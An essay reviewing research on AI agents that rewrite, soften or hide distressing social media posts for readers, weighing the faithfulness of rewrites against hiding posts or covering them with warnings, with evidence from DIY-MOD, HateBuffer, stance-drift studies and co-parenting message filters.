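These cases support the first step. But the researchers picked people who had such problems, so we can't tell from the interviews how often a post contains both harm and value. The harmful part also can't always be separated from the rest as easily as in Rex's case. One woman who had miscarried found a friend's pregnancy announcement devastating. The food was incidental to Rex's photographs, but removing the pregnancy from the announcement would leave nothing to read. Her agent could hide the announcement, or cover it until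 she felt ready, without rewriting it.

The second step is nearly true by definition, but it compares rewriting only with hiding. A warning that covers the post until the reader clicks keeps both parts. The warning has to be specific, though. An interviewee with a severe phobia of centipedes found Reddit's "Not Safe For Work" tag useless because it could mean anything.

*Are Conversational AI Agents the Way Out?* (2026) describes design work with immigrants and journalists. Several of the immigrants imagined an agent that would alter distressing news about people like them before they saw it, perhaps by changing its style or turning text into pictures. The idea also made participants uneasy, and one hoped that "our brains are not going to be robbed" by too much dependence on AI.

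### DIY-MOD's edits and what each one gives up

A DIY-MOD user describes what they want to avoid in ordinary words or uploads an example image. A chatbot asks follow-up questions, such as whether a filter for jewelry should cover every kind. The user then rates how distressing the subject is and chooses whether the filter applies to text, images or both, and whether it lasts a day, a week or indefinitely. The extension intercepts Reddit's posts before the browser displays them, changes any that match the filter, and marks them with a badge.

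Rashed and Jahanbakhsh describe each edit by three properties. *Semantic fidelity* is how well the edited post keeps the original meaning. *Trigger fidelity* is how closely the distressing element still resembles its original form, so here it should be low. *Perceptual smoothness* is how natural the result looks. Improving one tends to worsen another, as with a photo of Rex's friends at a restaurant.

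| Edit | What happens to the photo | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Blur or solid rectangle | A smear or a block covers the food, and the friends stay as they were | Smoothness, since the edit is obvious |
| Shrinking | The food stays in the picture but gets smaller | Some protection, since the trigger is still there |
| Inpainting | The food vanishes and a model paints a plausible table in its place | Semantic fidelity, since the scene never looked like that |
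| Replacement | Something harmless, such as stars or playing cards, takes the food's place | Semantic fidelity, and perhaps the mood of the picture |
| Restyling | The food, or the whole photo, becomes an impressionist or cubist painting, a pattern of dots, or a cartoon | Detail, and sometimes a fitting tone |
| Warning cover | A note hides the food and explains why | Everything underneath, until the reader clicks |

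For text there are only three edits. DIY-MOD can blur words, rewrite a passage, or cover the whole post with a warning.

Only some of these are rewrites, since a rectangle or a warning adds nothing that could be mistaken for the original. Inpainting is the clearest case of rewriting and the most deceptive, because the picture itself shows no sign that the table ever had food on it.

### How the software chooses an edit

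Making every possible version of every picture would cost too much, so DIY-MOD chooses among image edits in two stages.

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, checks whether the post matches a filter and predicts which edits would suit this person and this post. It keeps the most promising few, usually three.
2. The software makes those versions, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash where an edit needs new imagery. GPT-4o compares each version with the original and scores it, and the one with the highest score goes on the page.

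The score rewards smoothness, semantic fidelity and a prediction of how safe this particular person will feel. It subtracts a penalty for edits that trivialize a serious subject, such as a war photograph redrawn in the whimsical style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Dropping weak candidates early saves up to 75% of the computing, but the number of calls to a model can still be large:

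calls = N + 2Mₜ + Nₚ + 2KMₚ

Here N is the number of posts, Nₚ is the number with images, Mₜ and Mₚ are the numbers of texts and images that match a filter, and K is the number of versions made of each image. If someone filters out violence and opens a news community during a war, nearly everything in Reddit's first batch of 25 posts might match. With three versions of each image, that makes 25 + 50 + 25 + 150 = 250 calls.

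The first batch took roughly 5 to 15 seconds, and the slower image edits continued in the background. After that, readers mostly didn't have to wait, because the extension makes Reddit send the next batch when they are about 40% of the way through the current one. Newer models should shorten the first wait.

### What people did with it

In the first study, 15 Reddit users set up filters and browsed their own feeds during a one-hour video call. Some filters dealt with phobias and trauma, and others with everyday annoyances such as spoilers for a television series or talk of student loans. Participants said they felt more in control, and one remarked that "the ball now is in my court". They also liked being able to click through to the original when an edit was heavy-handed.

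An hour of ordinary browsing didn't always turn up a matching post, so some participants looked for one in communities they knew would upset them. A bigger problem with text filters was that a rewrite couldn't keep a post's meaning when the whole post was about the sensitive subject, and blurring all of it would have left nothing to read. DIY-MOD therefore often covered such posts with a warning.

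As with the pregnancy announcement, the third step of the argument fails when the hurtful part of a post is also its subject. For text, a tool designed to transform posts often ended up doing what a Bluesky labeler can do without rewriting them.

Twelve of the 15 participants came back for the second study. Each scrolled through two edited versions of the same feed, side by side, with 10 to 15 posts chosen to match that person's sensitivities. One version of each post was DIY-MOD's first-choice edit, and the software drew the other at random from its second to fifth choices. Asked which version better met their safety needs, participants picked the first choice 63% of the time for images and 79.1% for text, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

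A model can predict fairly well which edit a person will prefer, even among close alternatives. This is difficult because the same person may want different things from two similar posts. One woman wanted a random photo of an injured animal blacked out completely. When a similar photo accompanied news of a police case she had been following, she chose an impressionist version, which let her keep up with the case.

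These percentages are weak evidence for the fourth step, because every option was an edit. Neither study had a group whose matching posts were removed, so neither could show that people do better with altered posts than with none. Some of the preferred edits were also close to removal. One participant, who found crime pictures severely distressing, chose to cover them completely rather than blur them, explaining, "I'm not seeing any part of this."

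The samples were small and mostly Western, and the sessions were short. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so a new version of DIY-MOD would probably make better edits, but it would still need the missing comparison.

### Edits that let the reader stop thinking

In the second study, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh found that a good edit gives the reader *cognitive closure*, meaning that the reader understands enough to stop thinking about the subject. If an edit leaves a gap, the reader keeps thinking about what is missing. Blurred text made one participant "want to know more". Another disliked a seamless removal because it felt as if something was missing, and began to imagine what it was.

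Closure can come from information. One participant saw a vaccine infographic after DIY-MOD had removed the needle, guessed from the position of the hand that there had probably been a syringe, and was content not to see it. Another found closure in a cover with a note explaining why the image was hidden. Closure can also be emotional, when a harmless, complete scene replaces the upsetting one. Funny replacements worked especially well.

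This weakens the case for rewriting as the default, since a cover with a short explanation may satisfy a reader better than a seamless edit. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they asked 23 disabled social media users about filters for ableist comments, which insult or belittle disabled people. One expected to click "view original comment" about 80% of the time out of curiosity. Another thought a warning that named the kind of ableism would reduce the temptation, because a vague one invites people to check whether the AI was right. A third said that on a bad day even the name of the category could hurt.

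A controlled experiment suggests that the benefit of an edit can be lost when readers guess at the original. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 Korean speakers acted as moderators for a fictional news site and decided which of 100 comments to delete. Half of the comments were hateful. A control group of 20 read the originals. Another 20 read versions in which GPT-4o had softened the offensive expressions, for example from "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". The researchers had picked the paraphrases that best kept the meaning. The other two groups read versions that masked the target of the hatred, and one of these groups also had softened wording and buttons to reveal the original.

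| Measure | Original comments | Softened comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity of the hateful comments, from 1 to 5 | 3.94 | 3.66 |
| Fall in mood over the session, on a scale from −24 to 24 | 10.05 | 10.15 |
| Average time to finish | 18.1 minutes | 26.1 minutes |
| Decisions that matched the correct label | 79% | 80% |

The softened comments seemed less hateful, but readers felt just as bad afterwards and took eight minutes longer. Many kept trying to work out the original. One said of the phrase "a person with foggy mind" that "you can pretty much guess" the insult behind it. Park and colleagues suspect that the guessing and the extra time with the material canceled the relief. In the formula, b fell a little and c rose a lot.

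Still, 75% of the people who read softened comments agreed that the softening had protected their well-being, even though their mood had fallen just as far as everyone else's. Someone who scrolls for pleasure doesn't have to judge each comment, and so has less reason to guess. The experiment doesn't show that hiding the comments would have been better, because the control group read the originals.

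The results are encouraging for the third step of the argument. Participants could sort softened comments about as accurately as the originals, so enough of the meaning had survived. The exceptions were comments whose hatred lay in the word used for the target, such as a slur for Chinese or Japanese people. When a neutral word replaced the slur, the comment could look acceptable, and some participants later wanted to delete comments they had kept.

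### When the insult is the message

Most of the disabled users Heung and colleagues interviewed disliked the idea of AI rephrasing. They had seen only mock-ups, not a working tool, but their reasons don't depend on how good the software is. They said a gentler version "feels fake" and that it was patronizing to assume they needed one. One called it "diet ableism". Rephrasing wouldn't change what the harasser meant, and everybody else would still see the original, so the target would be the only person who didn't know what the comment said. Most preferred a content warning, which let them decide whether to look.

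These people may have reacted so differently from DIY-MOD's users partly because the DIY-MOD participants had volunteered to try a tool that edits posts. The posts also differ. Rex's friends don't aim their dinner posts at him, so removing the food doesn't mislead him about them. But when someone insults a reader, disguising the insult misinforms the reader about how that person behaves. Rewriting therefore looks most promising when the harmful element is incidental to what the author was saying, and least promising when the author meant it to hurt the reader.

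### Softening political posts

Political hostility lies somewhere between the two, because the author usually attacks a group or an opponent rather than the reader. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh suggest that a tool like theirs might soften antagonistic language in political posts or draw attention to shared values, so that people could engage with views they would otherwise scroll past. They did not test this. The idea is attractive because a ranking system that favors posts with appeal across party lines can only promote existing posts, whereas a rewriter could create more of them.

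Vigil's "Rewrite" button already does something similar to loaded language. Kang and colleagues describe the rewrites as neutral but equivalent in meaning, yet they know of no benchmark for checking this, and they leave user studies for later. Their language-model detector is also imperfect. In a test on 75 news articles, human annotators had not marked about 37% of the persuasion techniques it reported. A rewriter that relies on such a detector will sometimes change sentences that were fine.

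Another prototype is close to the proposal, but it edits for the person writing a post rather than the person reading it. *Towards a Humanized Social-Media Ecosystem* (Ameen and Islam, 2025) presents Human-Layer AI, an extension for Chrome and Edge. Its "Context-Aware Post Rewriter" works on the user's draft before the user posts it. In the paper's example, a user types "These people ruin everything about our town", and the software flags the phrasing and offers alternatives. The user posts one of them instead, "I'm concerned about recent changes in our community".

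For other people's posts, Human-Layer AI keeps to labels, ranking and hiding. It can put a credibility meter under a post, reduce the share of a topic in the feed, or hide abusive replies when strangers pile on. It chooses among possible actions by a formula:

J(a) = u(a) − λΩ(a) − βr(a)

In this formula, u is how useful the action is to the user, Ω is how much it interferes with the user's autonomy, and r is the estimated risk, which counts only above a threshold that the user can set. The weights λ and β set how much autonomy and risk matter. The same formula could in principle choose between hiding a post and rewriting it, but the choice would depend heavily on Ω, and Ameen and Islam give no values for it. In their abstract, they promise a plan for evaluating accuracy, usability and behavior, but they report no results from users.

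The milder sentence leaves out the blame. The author can approve that change, but a reader's agent that made the same edit would misrepresent the author, as the rewritten clinic post did.

Models can make text less angry. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI browsers' summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed any, and added anger to only 2.3% of those that had none. But hostility is also information. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, studied tools that polish messages for their senders. For every 10% of a message that the tool rewrote, readers lost 9.7% of the signal of how toxic the sender was, but less than 1% of the signal for topic or irony.

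Even a reader retrained on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, because polishing had made mildly dismissive and openly hostile messages nearly the same. If this carries over to tools that edit for readers, softening will preserve what a political post is about but hide how much its author despises the other side. That may be fine for someone who wants to follow a debate about a clinic, but it is bad for someone deciding whether to invite the author to chair a meeting.

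A calmer tone doesn't imply more moderate opinions, either. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) estimates that the release of ChatGPT made political comments on Reddit more civil but moved their positions further apart. This too is evidence about writers who use AI, but a reader's agent could produce the same combination of polite language and extreme views.

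No one knows whether softened posts would make readers feel warmer toward their opponents. The experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues made readers slightly warmer by moving hostile posts down without changing their words, and softening would have to do better to justify its extra risks. A proper test would assign some people to softened posts, some to demoted ones and some to none at all. It would also need far more people than DIY-MOD's 15. Stray and colleagues had to get 17,095 people to install an extension for their ranking experiment, because nearly half didn't keep it for a week. Members of that project gave Rashed and Jahanbakhsh access to its code, so the technical basis for a large trial already exists.

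### Does rewriting help people avoid what they should face?

Avoiding something frightening brings relief, but it can prolong the fear, because a person who never sees a spider can't learn that the sight is bearable. An agent that edits out every spider could make avoidance effortless and permanent. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that long-term avoidance may do psychological and social harm.

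Their reply draws on exposure therapy, in which patients approach a feared thing in steps, often starting with a weakened form of it, such as a photograph. An impressionist painting of a spider is also a weakened form. DIY-MOD's users can lower a filter's sensitivity over time or let it expire. For some people, the realistic alternative to an edited feed is to leave altogether, and one might bring them back. The interviewee with the centipede phobia had stopped visiting support forums, and the woman who had miscarried stayed off the internet for months, just when she most needed company.

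The reply works well for some edits and badly for others. Shrinking or restyling a spider leaves the reader with something to get used to, but inpainting removes the spider and so gives no exposure. Readers also liked edits that gave them closure by letting them stop thinking about the trigger, which conflicts with exposure because exposure requires staying with the trigger for a while.

A therapist also plans the steps and watches how the patient responds. When a DIY-MOD filter expires after a week, the unedited pictures return at full strength. The researchers consulted two practitioners who specialize in anxiety disorders, but they don't present DIY-MOD as a treatment, and they didn't follow anyone long enough to learn whether their fears grew or shrank. Developers could design an agent to weaken its edits gradually if the reader agreed, perhaps with a clinician's help.

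Some people avoid a subject without having a fear they need to overcome through practice, such as someone who avoids pregnancy announcements the month after a miscarriage. According to MIDAS's *Personalizing Content Moderation Through Pluralism*, a University of Michigan account of the project, people's sensitivities shifted so much that someone might be unable to face a subject today and feel entirely different next week. A filter that lasts a day or a week suits such distress better than a permanent one.

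People need to see some messages because they signal danger. Several of the disabled users told Heung and colleagues that they had to see hateful comments for their own safety, and one worried about filters that would hide death threats. Rewriting a threat as a complaint could be even worse than hiding it, because the target would read the message and conclude that there was nothing to fear.

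## What a faithful rewrite must keep, and how often models manage it

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rewrite keeps what the original conveyed. It has several parts, and a rewrite can succeed at only some of them. For example, a rewritten threat can keep every date and place in the original and still mislead the person who receives it.

- *Claims* are what the text states as fact, including how certain or general it is. "Often" and "always" make different claims.
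- *Stance* is how far the text favors or opposes something.
- *Tone* is the attitude the author shows, such as contempt or warmth.
- *Attribution* is who said what. "The mayor says the clinic loses money" becomes a different statement if the mayor drops out of it.
- *Implication* is what a reader would reasonably infer although the text doesn't state it.

The clinic post announced Tuesday's vote, called anyone who backs the closure "a heartless idiot" and ended "Come at 6." Here are two rewrites for a reader who asked for no personal insults:

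> A. Council votes Tuesday on closing the Elm Street clinic. I think closing it would be a serious mistake. Come at 6.

> B. Council votes Tuesday on closing the Elm Street clinic. Whatever your view, come at 6 and make yourself heard.

| Part | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Kept | Kept, but with a new suggestion that the public can speak |
| Stance | Kept (against the closure) | Lost |
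| Tone | Contempt lost, as the reader asked | Contempt lost, as the reader asked |
| Attribution | A sentence she didn't write appears as hers | An even-handed invitation appears as hers |
| Implication | Kept (come and oppose the closure) | Changed (supporters of the closure are welcome too) |

Rewrite B reads well and has no visible gap, so the reader has no reason to suspect that the resident opposes the closure. Rewrite A is much better, though it still presents wording she didn't write as hers. A note such as "reworded by your agent" would largely fix that. With the same note on rewrite B, the reader would know that the wording had changed, but not that the agent had removed an opinion.

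A better standard is whether a rewrite makes the changes the reader asked for and keeps everything else. A single overall score would be misleading here, because the reader wanted the tone to change.

### Ways to measure it

Logicians say that one text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For a post p and its rewrite r, this gives two checks:

- If p entails r, the rewrite has added nothing.
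- If r entails p, the rewrite has left nothing out.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) describes a practical way to run the first check, which is to look for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. If a text says that a mineral sample is "roughly" 1.5 percent water and the rewrite says "exactly", a true value of 1.49 percent fits the source but contradicts the rewrite. Nobody has to measure the sample to see that. Swapping the two texts gives the second check. For example, Rewrite B allows the possibility that the resident wants the clinic to close, which her post rules out.

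Entailment applies only to statements that can be true or false, so it doesn't cover a request such as "Come at 6". It also doesn't capture slant. "The clinic treated 4,000 people last year" and "The clinic treated only 4,000 people last year" entail each other, but the second sounds like an argument for closing the clinic.

Researchers who have thousands of texts to compare often use *embeddings* instead. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. The usual comparison between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

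cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. It takes little compute, but a text's subject affects its vector a great deal, while one small word may hardly affect it. As a result, "I am in favor of closing it" and "I am not in favor of closing it" can get a high similarity score.

A stance classifier directly measures how much a text favors something, so it should detect that rewrite B lost the resident's opposition. But it doesn't check dates or other facts, and it may classify a warm tone as support.

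Human judges can consider all five parts, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. They also usually compare the original and the rewrite side by side, whereas the agent's user sees only the rewrite. A more realistic test would show the original to some people and the rewrite to others, then ask both groups what the author thinks.

### Posts that change sides

The most direct evidence on stance comes from tools that edit for writers. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. In one task, the models edited real Twitter posts, which is fairly close to what a reader's agent would do. Their standing instructions were to keep the user's voice and meaning, and the requests were to "improve" a post, make it "more engaging" or write "a more polished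 version".

The researchers scored the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), as follows:

1. An embedding model turns the post into a vector.
2. A program compares this vector with the average vector of posts that people had labeled "in favor" and with the average of those labeled "against". The closer the post is to the first average, the higher its score.
3. Five embedding models each produce a score this way, and the final score is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

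If the original scores x and the rewrite scores y, the bias is

β = y − x

One author joked in a post, which they tagged as feminist, that wanting a better world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly". The post scored 0.704. A small Llama model removed the joke and turned the post into a proud declaration that advocating for equality makes the author "unapologetically beautiful". The rewrite scored 0.965, a bias of 0.261 toward feminism.

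Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, showed a statistically significant average bias on all six topics in the Twitter posts. The bias was toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, with no significant bias on a few topics. A model's stated opinion was a poor predictor of its bias, with a correlation of only 0.41. When asked about atheism, the models expressed favorable views, yet they tended to shift other people's posts against it.

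These averages exclude every rewrite that ended up on the opposite side from the original, because an author would be unlikely to publish it. That makes sense for a writing tool, but when an agent rewrites for a reader, the author never sees the result and can't reject it, so the excluded cases matter most. Tsirtsis and colleagues report them separately, and the table shows the share of rewrites that changed sides for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

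| Topic | Gemma, against → in favor | Gemma, in favor → against | Luna, against → in favor | Luna, in favor → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

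Some rewrites clearly reverse the author's stance. One author mocked the alarm about ice cracking in summer and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. The model's rewrite earnestly called the thinning ice alarming and ended with #ClimateAction. Only the sarcasm and the hashtag had expressed the author's stance, and the model replaced both.

Other score changes are less convincing. A post that joked about being pushed into becoming a vicar fell from 0.231 to 0.061 on the atheism scale after a rewrite that told much the same joke. On feminism, the classifiers agreed with the human labels for about 82% of posts, so some of the flips in the table may not be real. Random errors would produce flips in both directions, but Luna's feminism posts flipped about 20 times as often in one direction as in the other. The errors may not be random, however. A model that polishes a hostile post makes it sound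 more positive, and the classifiers may score that as support.

A bigger model didn't always help. On posts against feminism, the flip rate fell from 51.7% to 41.7% between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but rose from 30.0% to 35.7% between the small and large versions of Qwen3. The wording of the request may matter more. "Make this more engaging" encourages more changes than "remove the insult", which Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't test.

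### Mild opinions

An assistant that tells its user what somebody thinks can also exaggerate. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had a model write an argument for a given stance on one of 112 debate propositions, such as raising the fuel tax. A second call to the same model, with no memory of the first, read the argument and chose among five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The *stance preservation rate* is the average share of cases in which the second call recovered the original stance. For GPT-5.4, listing the stances from strong agreement to strong disagreement with "neutral" in the middle, it was

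(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 ≈ 0.593

Strong opinions nearly always survived rewriting, but mild ones survived only about one time in seven, and most of the rest became strong opinions. With ordinary prompts, none of the nine models scored above 0.7, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and letting it reason for longer raised its score to 0.775.

No model edited an existing post in this experiment, and people might also disagree about where "agree" ends and "agree strongly" begins. Still, an assistant does the second half of this task when it reads a post and reports the author's position. Liu and colleagues compared the models with human readers on one proposition, and the results suggest that both halves contribute to the drift. If so, an assistant might remove the anger from a neighbor's post but present their mild doubts about closing the clinic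 as firm opposition.

### What light edits change

A cautious developer might tell the agent to change as little as possible. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow such an instruction. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's edits with the student's. Some prompts asked for a general revision, while others asked for minimal edits or only grammar corrections.

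The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a little and in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. Those minimal edits also cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. In general revisions, the models increased both positive and negative emotional language.

One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". That condition may have come from the expert's comments, which a reader's agent would not have. But the emotional shifts were even larger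 when the models worked without comments, so the comments can't explain all the changes.

A study with a larger sample seems to have found the opposite. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish human-written texts, including 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT. They concluded that the core content survived, because 87% of the cosine similarities between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. But the rewrites differed less from one another in writing complexity than the originals did, with the variance falling by 21 to 50%.

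In both studies, models made different people's writing more alike. The findings on meaning differ, but much of the difference comes from how meaning was measured. Sourati and colleagues asked whether each rewrite stayed close to its original, and a rewrite can stay very close while losing a "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues used a stricter standard: whether a model changed more than the author would have. Their embeddings may reflect style as well as meaning, so some of the shift they call semantic could be the uniform style that Sourati and colleagues found. The studies also used different models and texts, and a model has more chances to change a conclusion in an argumentative essay than in a story.

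The reversed comparison clearly changes the meaning, but a few examples can't establish how often such reversals happen. Both studies suggest that a light edit usually keeps the subject and the main points, sometimes changes a qualification or a conclusion, and regularly makes the author sound more like everyone else. All of this evidence comes from tools for writers. If it also applies to an agent that polishes a reader's whole feed, the reader will still know what the neighbors are talking about but will find it harder to tell one neighbor's writing from another's.

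The kind of error also seems to change as models improve. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined documents that models had edited repeatedly. Deletions made up 70 to 73% of the damage with GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, which did worse overall, but only 22 to 27% with the stronger Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Most of the rest of the damage from the stronger models was altered content. A fluent but wrong sentence is much harder for a reader to notice than a gap in the text. However, repeated editing compounds errors, and a reader's agent would normally work from the original each time.

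### Can another model catch the mistakes?

An agent could ask a second model to compare each rewrite with its original and reject the bad ones. Kaliutau tested how well this works with models from 2026. The experiment started from 80 short passages and made one deliberate change in each, such as "often" to "always" or "may" to "will". Four models then judged whether the altered passage had the same meaning as the original, in three conditions:

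- *Bare edit.* The rest of the passage stayed as it was.
- *Full rewrite.* Gemma 4 31B reworded everything around the altered sentence, which itself stayed word for word the same.
- *Full rewrite with checklist.* The judges saw the same rewrites, plus an instruction to check claims, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causation.

The correct answer was always to reject the altered passage. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved it.

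| Judge | Bare edit | Full rewrite | Full rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

A judge that nearly always catches a changed qualifier in an otherwise identical text may miss the same change when the surrounding words also differ, as they usually do in a rewrite. In one case DeepSeek flagged the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. The checklist fixed most of these errors and made the prompt only slightly longer.

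The checklist might also make judges reject good rewrites. The experiment can't show whether it does, because it included only one kind of harmless change, an altered heading. GLM rejected about 10% of the rewrites with that change when it had the checklist. A false rejection is not very serious for an agent, which can still show, cover or hide the original.

Kaliutau planted the errors, so the table doesn't show how often rewriters make them. A small side check gives a better idea. Gemma 4 was told to keep every proposition and qualification, yet a review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible shift in meaning beyond the planted one in 20 of them. Some of these shifts may be trivial. The judges are also fairly small models, and the strongest ones available in late 2026 may do better, but a filter that processes every post in a feed will probably use a small, cheap model.

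Small changes in qualifiers matter more once other people repeat them. Kaliutau cites research by Sumner and colleagues on news coverage of health studies that had found only correlations. When a university's press release presented the correlation as cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not.

The audit of DIY-MOD's edits is the only test here of a tool that rewrites for readers. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh sampled 75 texts and 75 images that the extension had marked as modified. All 75 texts had been edited. Of the images, 66 (88%) had visibly changed, and the other nine were either untouched or changed in the wrong place. Four of the 66 changes didn't match what the user had asked to avoid, so 62 of the 75 images had a suitable edit.

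The audit's finding that all text edits succeeded suggests that the software is reliable, but it is little evidence of faithfulness. The audit counted whether an edit happened, and didn't compare the meaning before and after. Many of the text edits were warnings that covered the whole post, which can't distort its meaning. The sample also excluded any post that the extension should have changed but missed. DIY-MOD's own check on meaning relies on GPT-4o, and Kaliutau's results give reason to doubt an unaided model in that role.

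### When the tone is the information

Suppose a separated parent receives the message "You'll be sorry if the kids are late again." A calm version would be "Please bring the kids back on time." This keeps the request but drops the threat, which a filter for insults and swear words would miss because the original contains neither.

Apps for separated parents already filter incoming messages. BestInterest's description on Product Hunt says it automatically "filters, moderates, and neutralizes" emotionally charged messages from the other parent. BestInterest's founder recalled on the Coparent Academy Podcast first hiring a person to review incoming messages and pass them on. In an example from Lara Translate's *Divorced?*, the AI shows the reader only the question "will you get the kids at 3?" from a message that also calls the reader "a complete idiot" and says "I hate you".

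That keeps everything the parent needs for the afternoon. If the same insults arrive every week, the parent learns very little from reading them again. One App Store reviewer, who had suffered constant abuse on another co-parenting app, credits BestInterest with keeping the messages from becoming a trigger. A store review is weak evidence, but the reviewer's relief is easy to believe.

Filtering becomes dangerous when the pattern of insults changes. Suppose the sender goes from insulting the other parent about once a month to doing so every day. After filtering, both periods look like the same series of questions about pickup times. A parent deciding whether to meet the other one at home or in a public place needs to know that the hostility has increased. Chen and Chen found the same loss of information in messages that tools had polished for their senders. In *AI app that reframes emotionally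 charged texts*, the founder acknowledges that AI can "create harm or false information" and describes how hard it is to protect people from abuse without filtering too much.

The original messages can also be evidence. The Australian National University's guide *Post-Separation Parenting App Information* notes that separated parents, including those who fear the other parent, often value apps for collecting evidence. According to the University of East Anglia's *Co-parenting Apps*, these apps can help when one parent has used calls and texts to harass the other, partly because the apps record everything, and some local judges order parents to use them. A filter must therefore store every original, but storage alone isn't enough, because a parent who has seen only polite, rewritten questions has no reason to look for evidence.

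Two other co-parenting services help the sender edit the message instead. TalkingParents rates the tone of a draft as positive, neutral or negative and shows the rating only to the sender. OurFamilyWizard suggests rewrites that the sender can ignore. The recipient may still get a politer message than the sender first typed, but the sender chose those words and is responsible for them.

SoftBank, the Japanese telecom company, has software that softens a caller's voice without changing the words. SoftBank (2024) described a system called "Emotion Canceling", meant to protect call-center workers from abusive customers. SoftBank (2026) reports launching it commercially as SoftVoice on February 2, 2026, before Japanese rules requiring companies to protect staff from customer harassment take effect in October. The project's leader calls it a "mental shield" in Inquirer's *SoftBank AI to soften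 complaining customers’ voices for BPOs*. According to Nearshore Americas, the software lowers the pitch of high-pitched women's voices and raises the pitch of men's, and ten voice actors helped build it by recording hundreds of phrases in different emotional tones.

SoftVoice keeps a caller's words, so the worker still hears "I'm going to come down there and hurt someone", whereas a filter that removes hostile sentences might delete that warning. But some callers express their anger only through their voice. "Fine, I'll come and sort it out myself" could be a threat or an offer to collect a parcel, and softening the voice removes the best clue to which one the caller means. The worker at least knows that the software is running and can be on guard.

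An agent can often remove the insults from a message and still convey that it was hostile. For example, it could show a parent "Will you get the kids at 3?" with the label "Insults removed, third hostile message this week". The parent would then learn that things are getting worse without reading the abuse. An agent should never paraphrase a suspected threat, because the exact words may determine how serious the danger is. It should show the original or cover it with a specific warning. Threats can be polite, so the agent will sometimes miss one. If the sender has a history of abuse, covering whole messages is therefore safer than rewriting any of them.

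### Doesn't selection mislead too?

A defender of rewriting can rightly reply that hiding posts also misinforms readers, by giving them a false picture of the posts as a whole. A small example shows that this distortion can be large.

Suppose 100 residents each post about the clinic, 60 against closing it and 40 in favor. Half of the opponents include an insult, but only a tenth of the supporters do. A filter that hides posts with insults removes 30 by opponents and four by supporters, which leaves 30 against the closure and 36 in favor. Opponents are 60% of the residents but wrote only 45% of the posts the reader sees, so the reader thinks they are the minority. With a perfect rewriter, all 100 posts would remain and the reader would see that 60% oppose the closure.

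Now suppose that a fraction f of the opponents' rewritten posts come out in favor of the closure. Ignoring the supporters' four rewrites, the opponents' share of the feed is

(60 − 30f) / 100

If f is 19%, about Luna's rate for posts against feminism, the share is 54%, which is much closer to the truth than hiding gets. If f is 61%, Gemma 3 12B's rate, the share is 42%, which is worse than hiding. The two methods are equally inaccurate when f is about 48%, so a mediocre rewriter can give a more accurate picture of the town than a filter that makes no errors in hiding posts.

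However, at 19% the rewriter makes about six residents appear to support a closure that they oppose. The reader may greet one of them as an ally or repeat that opinion to someone else. Hiding posts gives the reader a wrong impression of the town, but it never attributes false views to a particular neighbor.

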